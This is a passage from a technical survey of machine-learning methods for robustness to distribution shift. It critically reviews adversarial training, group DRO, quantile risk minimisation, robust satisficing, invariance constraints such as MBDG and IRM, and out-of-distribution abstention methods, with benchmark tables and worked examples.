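Perturbations with a loss below μ get no weight, and γ makes the weights add up to 1. A training program can then draw perturbations from this distribution and average their losses. Suppose Δ has three equal regions with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. With μ = 0.5, the weights are 0, 1/6 and 5/6, and the average loss is 0.93. With μ = 0, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the average is 0.78. As μ approaches the highest loss, the distribution concentrates on the worst perturbations.

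Robey and colleagues use μ = 0 in practice because it is easier to sample from, although it understates the worst case. They also require the loss on unperturbed images to stay below a level ρ. Their algorithm, DALE, starts with a random perturbation, repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the loss while adding noise, and keeps it within Δ. It then takes a gradient step on the model and updates the multiplier for the unperturbed loss. If the loss is convex in the model's output, the model class is rich, and both losses converge uniformly, then at least one minimiser at the best multiplier has an unperturbed loss that exceeds ρ by no more than the sampling error. As in the previous sections, training is not guaranteed to find that minimiser.

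DALE was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack used 20 gradient steps to search for a harmful perturbation that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range.

| Training method | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| On attacked images | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
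| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE with multiplier fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |

Robey and colleagues attribute DALE's robustness to its changing multiplier, since none of the ten fixed values they tried reached 50% accuracy under attack. The evidence is weak. The fixed value of 0.1 beat DALE at ρ = 0.5 on both measures. It was also the smallest value they tried, and accuracy under attack had mostly risen as the value fell, so a smaller one might have passed 50%.

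### Known groups

When developers know which groups may become more or less common, they can let 𝒬 contain every mixture of those groups. As the previous section noted, a limit that holds in every group also holds in every mixture, so the robust constraint becomes one ordinary constraint per group, R_g(θ) ≤ c.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies this to patients grouped by which medical tests their doctors ordered. The proportion of patients in each group reflects past practice and may change as practice does. The mixture assumption would fail if, for example, doctors began ordering a test for milder cases.

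In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues minimise the loss of the worst group, a method called group DRO. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group that acts as a multiplier. For each example, it raises the group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and takes a gradient step scaled by the group's weight. This changes the running time by less than 5%.

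They tested it on three tasks in which a misleading cue usually matches the label. In Waterbirds, which they made by pasting bird photographs onto new backgrounds, waterbirds mostly appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, few of the blond celebrities are men. In MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, contradictions often contain words like "never".

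The table gives test accuracy in the worst group. "Strong" regularisation means a much heavier penalty on large parameters for the two image tasks, and stopping training early for MultiNLI.

| | Ordinary, standard | Group DRO, standard | Ordinary, strong | Group DRO, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

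With standard regularisation, a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, including those in the rarest group. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so it already satisfies any reasonable constraint on those losses, and group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. The failure is in generalisation, since the network may have memorised the 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognise others. Strong regularisation prevents the network from fitting every example, so some training errors remain, and group DRO keeps them from concentrating in the rare group. Ordinary training with strong regularisation lets them concentrate there, which is why its Waterbirds result falls to 21.3%.

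Even with strong regularisation, small groups generalise worse. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 in the largest. To account for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the loss of each group of size n during training. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. The added term has the same role as the sampling error ζ in the earlier guarantees, but it is not a proven bound because C is tuned.

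Giving every group equal total weight is simpler than group DRO and sometimes nearly as good. After a wider search over settings, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Some fixed set of weights always gives the robust solution when the losses are convex, but such weights may not exist when they aren't, for the same reason that no penalty coefficient solved the cosine problem.

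These tests favour the method because they often tune its settings on validation data with many examples from the rare groups, a practice that Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. In their own tests, with little data and almost no rare examples for validation, tuning became unreliable. Group labels were also hard to get, because people often cannot label the data by hand and an automatic tool struggled with very small groups. The most consistent method they tested adds artificially altered images to the training data and needs no group labels. However, they applied group DRO to an already trained model, which is not its usual use.

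Constraints on known groups also protect only against mixtures of those groups. Eastwood and colleagues tested group DRO on ColoredMNIST, where red digits had an 80% chance of belonging to the first class in one training domain and a 90% chance in the other. Any mixture of the two gives a chance between 80% and 90%. In the test domain the chance was 10%, and group DRO scored 27% to 29%, about the same as ordinary training and far below random guessing.

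### Success in most domains

Eastwood and colleagues propose quantile risk minimisation for the high-probability requirement in the first section. The method treats the training domains as random draws from a larger population of domains and minimises the risk level that the model stays within in a share α of that population. The training program measures the risk in each training domain, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of those risks, and adjusts the model to lower the curve's α-quantile. The smooth curve extends past the highest measured risk, so it allows for new domains with higher risk than any in training.

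The estimated quantile provably approaches the true one as the number of domains and the number of samples in each both grow. This result assumes nothing about the type of shift, but it requires many domains. Suppose a fixed model fails in 10% of all hospitals. It has a 59% chance of passing in all of five randomly chosen hospitals, so five successes are weak evidence that a model is reliable. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence takes 29 successes in a row, and more if the model was chosen by training.

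The results on iWildCam, the wildlife photographs, come from 243 training cameras and 48 new ones:

| Training method | Average risk | Risk not exceeded at 90% of cameras | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO did worse than ordinary training even at the worst new camera, so a low worst-case risk in training did not carry over to new cameras. Quantile training improved all three measures. Its lower average is surprising, since ordinary training minimises the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few, or that the new cameras are not random draws from the same population, because the benchmark's test domains tend to be harder. If the second explanation is right, the theorem does not apply to this test,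 even though the method did well on it.

*Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) relays a more basic criticism from Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability. Using a single distribution over domains still assumes that training and future data come from the same source, but at the level of domains rather than individual examples. That is correct, though this assumption is weaker than the usual one. A hospital chain may reasonably regard its next hospital as similar to a random one of its existing 40 without believing that all 40 have the same mix of patients.

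### Letting the violation grow with the shift

All the sets so far have a boundary. The model must meet its limit in full for a distribution just inside and owes nothing for one just outside. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, remove the boundary. The developers choose an acceptable loss τ, somewhat above the lowest achievable on the training data, and minimise k subject to

$$
\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \tau+k\,d(Q,P)\quad\text{for every distribution } Q.
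$$

At zero distance the loss must be at most τ, and further away it may exceed τ by k per unit of distance. The number k measures the model's fragility. With the Wasserstein distance, the condition becomes

$$
\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z')-k\,d(z,z')\big\}\Big]\le\tau,
$$

which contains the same expression as the dual of the Wasserstein ball. There the program looks for the best price of distance, λ, for a given radius. Here it looks for the smallest price, k, that keeps the total within τ.

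Long and colleagues use a stocking problem to show that the robust and satisficing approaches can give different decisions. A company can order goods for many locations now or pay twice as much for emergency deliveries later. It knows only that total demand will not exceed r. In the worst case, all the demand falls where the company has no stock, so if r is small enough relative to the number of locations, the robust solution is to order nothing in advance and meet all demand with emergency deliveries. The satisficing solution always orders some goods in advance.

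For the two hospitals, satisficing gives only a weak guarantee. If at most half of healthy patients may get false alarms and τ is 5%, the best threshold is 0 and k is about 1.5. The guaranteed limit on the miss rate is then 20% at a distance of 0.1, and it exceeds 100% at B's distance of 1. At that threshold, the program actually misses 16% of B's sick patients. The guarantee is weak because, as before, it combines the Wasserstein distance with a loss that jumps.

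Li and colleagues compare the methods by the extra loss they risk on the shifted data. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the bound for ordinary training includes L times the distance of the shift. A Wasserstein ball replaces that distance with the part outside the ball, and satisficing replaces L with k, which is never larger than L. Both methods also add a term that grows with the protection. By their analysis, the ball is better when developers know the size of a shift but not its direction. Satisficing can do better when they know the direction but greatly underestimate the size.

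Developers often pick r or τ by cross-validation, testing each value on held-out parts of the training data. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites experiments in which satisficing generally beat robust optimisation when both were tuned this way. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) found satisficing less sensitive to the chosen value. But held-out training data come from the same distribution as the rest, so cross-validation can show how much protection against sampling error is worthwhile, but not how much is needed against a shift to a new hospital.

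### The objection that nobody knows the right set

Every guarantee in this section depends on the shift set, or on a distance that plays the same role, which the developers must supply. The guarantee doesn't cover hospital B if B lies outside the set, but a set that includes almost any shift makes the program flag everyone.

The impossibility theorems in the previous section suggest that mathematics cannot remove this difficulty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r or τ without information about the shift. Ordinary training faces the same objection, because it amounts to choosing a set with one member.

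Some researchers try to learn the set from data. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) builds it with statistical methods that tolerate a wrong model of how the data arise. The diagnostic-transport method of 2026 finds where a model's predicted distributions differ from observed outcomes and moves the set accordingly. Both can improve the set's shape, but only for errors that appear in the available data.

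The most relevant data for a shift between hospitals are earlier shifts between hospitals. One comparison, such as that of Heidelberg and Düsseldorf by Netzer and colleagues, is too little evidence to show how far scores usually move. A few dozen would show that, and also whether scores move together, as the set in the third row of the table assumes, or only for a few patients.

Singh and colleagues propose letting whoever uses the model choose how cautious to be. In their example, an engineer has data from European hospitals but doesn't know where doctors will use the diagnostic model. The engineer trains one model for a whole range of CVaR levels, from the average over domains to the worst domain. Each doctor, who probably knows the local patients better than the engineer does, then selects a level at deployment. A doctor can choose the average if the hospital is much like those in the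 training data, or a more cautious level if the setting is unfamiliar. But the levels only reweight the domains in the training data, so even the most cautious one offers no guarantee for a hospital unlike any of them.

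## Can invariance across domains be imposed as a constraint?

Developers with no data from a new hospital may still know what tends to differ between hospitals, such as how their laboratories stain cells. They can then require the model to make the same prediction for the same cells when two laboratories stain them differently.

### From the worst domain to a constraint

In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey and colleagues look for the lowest possible risk in the worst domain, including domains that nobody has sampled. They make two assumptions about how domains differ:

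- A function G, the transformation model, turns an underlying input x into the version G(x, e) that appears in domain e. For cell images, x represents the cells and G adds a hospital's stain and lighting.
- The label rule stays the same, so G(x, e) has the same label probabilities as x. A G that turned digits upside down would break this assumption, because a 6 would become a 9.

With both assumptions, the worst-domain problem needs only the underlying distribution and G:

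$$
\min_f\ \max_{e}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(G(X,e)),Y)\big]
$$

A model is G-invariant if f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every domain e and almost every x. Its loss is then the same in every domain, so the maximum disappears:

$$
\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=f(G(x,e))\ \text{ for almost every } x \text{ and every } e.
$$

The two problems are equivalent only if the search is limited to G-invariant models. The result does not prove that the best model for the worst domain must be G-invariant.

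Exact equality is hard to enforce, so Robey and colleagues relax it to

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f(X),f(G(X,e))\big)\big]\le\gamma\quad\text{for every } e,
$$

where d measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. They use the KL divergence. Setting γ = 0 restores the exact constraint, and a positive γ changes the optimal value by at most Lγ, where L is the fastest rate at which that value changes with γ. The relaxed constraint is no longer pointwise, since it limits an average over x.

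### A bound with no term for the number of domains

Let P* be the optimal value with exact invariance in all domains, and D̂* the value of the dual problem that developers can solve with N samples and the training domains. Robey and colleagues state that, with high probability,

$$
|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\ \le\ L\gamma+k\varepsilon(1+\Lambda)+O\big(\sqrt{\ln N/N}\big).
$$

Here ε measures how closely the network can approximate the ideal class of functions, Λ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter problem, and k is a constant. The last two terms resemble those in Chamon and colleagues' bound for unchanged data.

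The bound is the same for one training hospital as for fifty, even though P* depends on every possible hospital and D̂* depends only on those in the training data.

A small example shows what is missing. Suppose the shape in an image always determines its label, but a network that classifies by shape misreads 10% of the images. A second network classifies by colour, which matches the label in 95% of the underlying images. The model class contains both networks and all weighted averages of their outputs. The training domains differ only in brightness, which affects neither network. A new domain then swaps the colours. Both assumptions hold, because shape still determines the label.

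Training picks the colour network, which has a 5% error rate and satisfies the constraint in every training domain. Requiring exact invariance in all domains would rule it out and leave the shape network, which has a 10% error rate. The two optimal values therefore differ by five percentage points no matter how many images the developers collect, although the stated bound shrinks to zero as γ falls and N grows. In the new domain, the colour network is wrong 95% of the time.

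The problem is that one step of the proof requires the model trained on the sampled domains to have at least as high a risk as the best model that satisfies the constraints everywhere. This is true if the trained model also satisfies the constraints in the unsampled domains, but the developers need to find out whether it does. The bound is more convincing if the training domains already contain every kind of change that matters. Robey and colleagues say that a learned G cannot be expected to capture all the variation in unseen domains.

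### Learning the transformations from images

Nobody can write a formula for how stains differ between hospitals, so Robey and colleagues learn G with MUNIT, a network that translates images from one style to another. MUNIT separates an image into its content and a code for its appearance, then combines the content with a random appearance code to make a new version of the image.

The MBDG algorithm makes an altered version of each image in a batch. It measures the average loss on the originals and the average divergence between the predictions for the two versions. It then updates the model and the multiplier by the Lagrangian method, with γ as the constraint level. Because one multiplier covers all the training domains, the algorithm limits the average divergence across them, not the divergence in each domain.

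Robey and colleagues tested MBDG on four benchmarks. Camelyon17-WILDS contains the cell images, and FMoW-WILDS contains aerial photographs labelled by land use. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of subject. ColoredMNIST contains the coloured digits from the previous section, with the link between colour and label reversed in the third domain. The table gives accuracy in domains left out of training. Invariant risk minimisation is an earlier method, discussed below.

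| | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | MBDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 73.3% | 60.9% | 94.8% |
| FMoW-WILDS | 51.3% | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| PACS, average | 83.0% | 81.5% | 85.6% |
| ColoredMNIST, average | 36.7% | 40.3% | 68.5% |
| ColoredMNIST, colours reversed | 10.0% | 23.1% | 63.5% |

The large gain on Camelyon17 makes sense because stain and lighting fit the assumptions well and MUNIT can imitate them. On PACS, most of the gain came from sketches, but on paintings MBDG scored 80.6%, below the 83.2% of ordinary training.

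ColoredMNIST involves a concept shift, which, as Robey and colleagues point out, violates the theorem's assumptions. The theorem therefore does not explain why MBDG works on this dataset. MBDG works because MUNIT can turn a red 5 into a green 5, and the constraint then forces the classifier to ignore colour.

They also tried a fixed weight instead of a multiplier on ColoredMNIST. This version averaged 58.1%, ten points below MBDG, and they present the gap as evidence for adapting the multiplier. But the fixed-weight version also adds altered images to the main loss. A version that adds these images and still adapts its multiplier averaged 59.0%, so adaptation may account for only about one point of the gap. It is unclear why the altered images lowered accuracy so much. Adapting the multiplier did help enforce the constraint, since with fixed weights the divergence in one domain never fell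 to the margin of 0.025.

### Separating content from appearance

MBDG needs a transformation network trained in advance, and learning one requires domain labels. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization*, propose a method, DDG, that needs neither. It trains one encoder, s, for the features that determine the label, another, v, for everything else, and a decoder, D, that draws an image from the two. For almost every pair of images x and x′, the constraint is

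$$
d\big(x,\ D(s(x),v(x'))\big)\le\gamma.
$$

Redrawing x with the appearance of x′ must therefore give an image close to x. This constrains the images rather than the predictions, so it is less direct than G-invariance. The margin γ also has a different role. If γ were zero, the redrawn image could not depend on x′, and s(x) would have to store the colours and style of x as well as its content. A useful γ must be large enough to let the appearance change but small enough to keep the label fixed. This is hard with the pixel-by-pixel distance used in the experiments, because changing the background can alter more pixels than changing the digit.

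The published algorithm also assigns zero violation, rather than a negative value, to a pair within the margin, so its multiplier can rise but never fall. The algorithm therefore behaves more like a growing penalty than the usual Lagrangian method.

DDG raised average accuracy from 87.2% with ordinary training to 88.9% on PACS, and from 95.6% to 96.6% on Camelyon17. Adding redrawn images to the training data raised accuracy further, to 89.3% and 96.9%. DDG's duality bound, like MBDG's, has no term for the number of domains.

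*Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2025) uses disentanglement constraints to compress a network that identifies why an input is unusual. When one factor such as brightness changes, only the part of the smaller network's representation assigned to that factor should change. The method requires a larger network that already separates the factors at least partly.

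### Invariant risk minimisation

Another approach allows predictions to change with the domain but requires the relationship between the model's features and the label to stay the same. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, divide a model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. They solve

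$$
\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e,
$$

where R_e is the risk in domain e. The same classifier must be the best one for these features in every training domain.

In ColoredMNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. Suppose Φ keeps only colour. With a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, the best classifier outputs 90% in the first domain and 80% in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain, so if Φ keeps only shape, one classifier is best in all of them. The constraint therefore allows shape and excludes colour.

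Each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, which makes this a two-level problem. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls it generally infeasible to solve and notes that Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. As *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) explains, this practical version fixes w as a single number and looks for features that make it approximately optimal. With w = 1, the model's output is Φ itself, and training minimises

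$$
\sum_e\Big\{R_e(\Phi)+\beta\,\Big(\tfrac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big\}.
$$

This is a fixed penalty with coefficient β, so the problems with choosing a coefficient apply here too.

Even a penalty of zero does not guarantee an invariant model. It means only that multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in any training domain. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that this condition can be too weak even when the inputs are only two bits.

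For example, let the label be +1 or −1, and suppose shape matches it 90% of the time in every domain, while colour matches it 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. A model that uses only shape outputs ±0.8, with zero penalty and a squared loss of 0.36 in every domain. Another model outputs ±0.96 when colour agrees with shape and ±0.29 when it does not, always with the sign that shape indicates. Its penalty is also zero, and its losses in the training domains are lower, at 0.24 and 0.30, so training selects it. But its loss rises to 0.76 in a domain where colour matches the label only 10% of the time. This model violates the original constraint, because an output of 0.96 corresponds to different label probabilities in the two training domains.

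Solving the original problem would not help with too few domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that a linear model can satisfy the constraint while relying on unstable features. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) gives their condition for avoiding this, which is to have more training domains than unstable features.

With too few training domains, a combination of unstable features can look invariant. Suppose two features are noisy signals of the label, with strengths 1 and 3 in one training domain and 3 and 1 in the other. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has strength 4 in both domains. In a new domain where both strengths are −1, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training domain with strengths 1 and 1 would have shown that the sum isn't invariant, because its strength there is 2.

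For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that has almost no invariance penalty but behaves much like an ordinarily trained one once the new data differ enough from the training data. Hospitals can differ in stain, scanner, patient age and many other respects, so a handful of training hospitals is a weak basis for this method.

### No single independence constraint suits every shift

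Many methods require some form of statistical independence between a model's features and an attribute that should not matter, such as colour or hospital. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that the right form depends on how the attribute is related to the label. They look for the independence conditions that hold for the features that cause the label, because a model that violates those conditions will have higher risk under some shift.

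| Relationship between attribute and label | Are the causal features independent of the attribute? | Are they independent among inputs with the same label? |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| The label causes the attribute | not in general | yes |
| The two share a cause | yes | not in general |
| The way the data were selected links them | not in general | yes |

In ColoredMNIST, the label causes the colour, so features that reveal the label also carry information about the colour. Making these features independent of colour would remove useful information about the label. Comparing only digits with the same label avoids this.

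Comparing examples with the same label is wrong when the label and the domain share a cause. Suppose a pathologist diagnoses cancer more readily than others and also uses a particular stain. The patients' cells don't depend on the stain. But among patients diagnosed with cancer, those whose slides have this pathologist's stain have milder-looking cells on average. Requiring features to be independent of the stain among patients with the same diagnosis would therefore penalise the features that the model needs.

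Neither column has a "yes" in every row, and by the theorem, no constraint of this type can. If the distribution of the causal features also differs between domains, the comparison has to be made within each domain. The theorem does not directly cover G-invariance, which is not an independence condition because it compares two versions of the same input.

Kaur and colleagues then built CACM, a method that selects the constraint according to the relationship. They tested it on coloured and rotated digits, on photographs of toys with different lighting and camera angles, and on the Waterbirds images from the previous section. MMD matches the features across domains, and C-MMD matches them separately for each label. The Waterbirds figures are for the worst group.

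| | Ordinary | Invariant risk minimisation | MMD | C-MMD | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 30.9% | 50.0% | 29.7% | 29.4% | 70.4% |
| Digits, rotation | 61.9% | 61.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Digits, both | 25.2% | 39.6% | 24.1% | 32.2% | 54.1% |
| Toys, lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 85.4% |
| Toys, angle | 78.6% | 75.7% | 76.7% | 76.9% | 80.5% |
| Toys, both | 64.0% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 61.0% | 69.6% |
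| Waterbirds | 66.0% | 61.2% | 68.1% | 77.0% | 84.5% |
| Waterbirds with weather effects | 37.0% | 37.7% | 45.2% | 52.3% | 70.5% |

CACM has more information than the other methods because it uses attributes such as the lighting in each toy image. A fairer test gives every version that information and changes only the constraint. On the lighting task, accuracy was 72.7% when the constraint required unconditional independence and 79.7% when it required independence among toys of the same class. The correct constraint, which compares toys of the same class within each domain, reached 85.4%. With an incorrect constraint, raising the penalty coefficient eventually reduced accuracy to below 40%.

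These image tests cover only attributes that are unrelated to the label or caused by it. The other relationships were tested only on simple synthetic data, where neither of two common constraints was best on all three datasets. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints are necessary but not sufficient, and cannot remove the influence of an unrecorded attribute. Data alone often cannot distinguish the last three relationships in the first table, so someone has to know how the data arose.

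### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that tests all methods under the same conditions. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), they compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets and found that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Robey and colleagues summarise the study as showing that no existing method significantly outperformed carefully tuned ordinary training.

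How methods are evaluated can matter more than which method is chosen. In Robey and colleagues' comparison on Camelyon17, MBDG scored 94.8% and ordinary training scored 73.3%. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on the same dataset, ordinary training scored 95.6%. Zhang and colleagues chose each model's settings using data from the test hospital, which developers preparing for an unknown hospital would not have. They also used a different network and averaged over five hospitals. Part of MBDG's 20-point advantage may therefore depend on how the methods were tested.

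PACS results from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) allow a more recent comparison:

| Source of the PACS results | Ordinary | Invariant risk minimisation | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | 83.0% | 81.5% | 85.6% (MBDG) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 87.2% | 84.6% | 88.9% (DDG) |
| *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* | 83.8% | 81.1% | 86.4% (SAGM) |

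In each row, invariant risk minimisation does worse than ordinary training, and the best specialised method does about two to three points better. SAGM looks for parameters around which the loss stays low and doesn't impose invariance across domains, so its gain isn't evidence for invariance constraints. Fishr, which matches the variation of gradients across domains, scored 85.5% in the same 2026 comparison. CORAL, which matches feature covariances, scored 83.5%, slightly below ordinary training.

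Other recent results are mixed too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that quantile risk minimisation beats ordinary training on the DomainBed average, but warns that averages can mislead and that datasets with four or six domains have too few to compare performance in rare, difficult domains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduces a method that beats ordinary training by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three benchmarks when the pretrained part of the network stays fixed. When the researchers trained the whole network, the new method scored 95.0% on PACS photographs, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for invariant risk minimisation. Photographs are the easiest PACS domain, however, so no method had much room to improve on these scores.

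The 2020 finding therefore needs a small correction. Some newer methods beat ordinary training, usually by a few points, but invariance is not consistently the reason. Accuracy also doesn't show whether an invariance constraint holds in a new domain. On Camelyon17, Robey and colleagues found that applying G changed MBDG's predictions much less than those of ordinary training, but they used images from the training hospitals. A new hospital could run the same check without any diagnoses by having its own laboratory and a training hospital's laboratory stain neighbouring slices of the same tissue, then comparing the model's predictions.

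## When should a model abstain instead of answering?

Invariance helps with familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, but not when the training data do not determine an input's label or when none of the model's labels is right. In those cases a model can abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the input to a person or a fallback system.

A model can meet a limit on errors alone by never answering, so developers also limit how often it may abstain. They set the abstention limit on in-distribution data, because shifted data may consist entirely of inputs the model cannot label.

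Research on abstaining, often called selective prediction, goes back to work on character recognition in the 1950s. Most of it assumes that the data do not change, and uses abstention for borderline cases. For example, hospital A's program could clear patients who score below 0.355, flag those who score above 1.645 and refer the rest to a doctor. It would then miss 5% of sick patients and raise false alarms for 5% of healthy ones, while referring 31% of each group. At hospital B, with the same thresholds, it would still miss 26% of sick patients, because they score below 0.355 and are cleared instead of referred. To abstain on the right inputs after a shift, a program needs some information from the new setting, such as unlabelled inputs or advice from a person.

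### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, write abstention as a constrained problem. Their method, WOODS, trains a classifier f together with a detector g that marks each input "known" or "unknown". Developers can rarely collect examples of unknown classes in advance, but a deployed classifier receives them mixed in with ordinary inputs. WOODS uses this unlabelled mixture, in which a share π of the inputs comes from unknown classes:

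$$
\begin{aligned}
& P_{\text{wild}}=(1-\pi)P_{\text{in}}+\pi P_{\text{out}} \\[4pt]
\min_\theta\quad & P_{\text{wild}}\big[g_\theta(x)=\text{known}\big] \\
\text{subject to}\quad & P_{\text{in}}\big[g_\theta(x)=\text{unknown}\big]\le\alpha, \\
& P_{\text{in}}\big[f_\theta(x)\ne y\big]\le\tau.
\end{aligned}
$$

The model is trained to mark as much of the deployment data "unknown" as possible. The constraints limit the rate at which it marks in-distribution data "unknown" to α and its classification error rate on that data to τ.

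Suppose 10% of deployment inputs come from unknown classes and α is 5%. The detector may mark at most 5% of the inputs from known classes, which is 4.5% of the deployment data. Any further inputs it marks must come from the unknown classes.

In practice, Katz-Samuels and colleagues replace the 0-or-1 counts with smooth losses and train with the augmented Lagrangian method. For two classes, they prove that the solution exceeds each limit by at most a multiple of the sampling error. Its loss on unknown inputs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most a multiple of the sampling error divided by π, the share of deployment data that comes from unknown classes. If that share is 1%, the sampling error is multiplied by 100. They acknowledge that the measure of model flexibility in their bound tends to be uninformative for deep networks.

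In the paper's tests on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the share of unknown inputs that the method let through was on average 48 percentage points lower than for a strong baseline that used no deployment data.

### Unfamiliar inputs that the model could answer

The WOODS mixture leaves out covariate-shifted inputs, such as a car in the snow. Both constraints cover only in-distribution data, so nothing in training prevents the model from learning to label the snowy car "unknown".

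This damages the classifier too, because the detector uses the same outputs. It computes an energy,

$$
E(x)=-\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)},
$$

where f_j is the network's output for class j, and marks an input "unknown" if its energy is above zero. That requires every output to be low. Training therefore pushes down all the outputs for the snowy car, including the one for "car", until the classifier can hardly tell the classes apart.

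Bai and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Half of their deployment data were photographs with added noise, and a tenth were pictures of house numbers, which belong to no CIFAR-10 class. WOODS classified 52.8% of the noisy photographs correctly, compared with 75.1% for ordinary training. When the deployment data contained no noisy photographs, WOODS scored 76.4%.

SCONE changes one constraint in WOODS. At most a share α of in-distribution inputs may have an energy above a negative margin η. Setting η = 0 gives WOODS. To lower an input's energy, the network has to raise at least one output, and the accuracy constraint favours raising the correct one. Inputs with similar features get similar outputs, so the energy of slightly shifted inputs falls too.

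Bai and colleagues prove a proposition to support this reasoning. It assumes the following:

- There are two classes, and the network's outputs are F/2 and −F/2, so the sign of F gives the class.
- The features are fixed, and F changes by at most L per unit of distance between features.
- Every covariate-shifted input has features within a distance δ of those of an in-distribution input with the same label.
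- α and τ are both zero, so the network classifies every in-distribution input correctly and gives it an energy below η.

If η < −log 2 − Lδ/2, the network classifies every covariate-shifted input correctly and marks it "known".

The proof uses the fact that the energy is never below −log 2 − |F|/2, so an energy below η requires |F| to exceed Lδ. Moving by less than δ changes F by less than Lδ, which isn't enough to change its sign.

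The proposition supports the classifier but not the detector. With outputs of F/2 and −F/2, the energy is at most −log 2 for any input, so the network would also mark a deer "known". The evidence that SCONE still detects unknown classes comes from experiments. The last column of the table gives the share of house numbers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution photographs.

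| | Accuracy, noisy photographs | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 94.8% | 35.6% |
| WOODS (η = 0) | 52.8% | 94.9% | 2.1% |
| SCONE, η = −2 | 58.5% | 95.0% | 3.2% |
| SCONE, η = −10 | 84.7% | 94.7% | 10.9% |
| SCONE, η = −20 | 84.6% | 94.8% | 19.0% |

With a margin of −10, SCONE improves on ordinary training in both respects, but it accepts five times as many unknown inputs as WOODS. About 22 points of its 32-point accuracy gain over WOODS only recover what WOODS lost relative to ordinary training. The other ten depend on having deployment data with the same kind of noise, since SCONE scored 76.5% when the mixture contained no noisy photographs.

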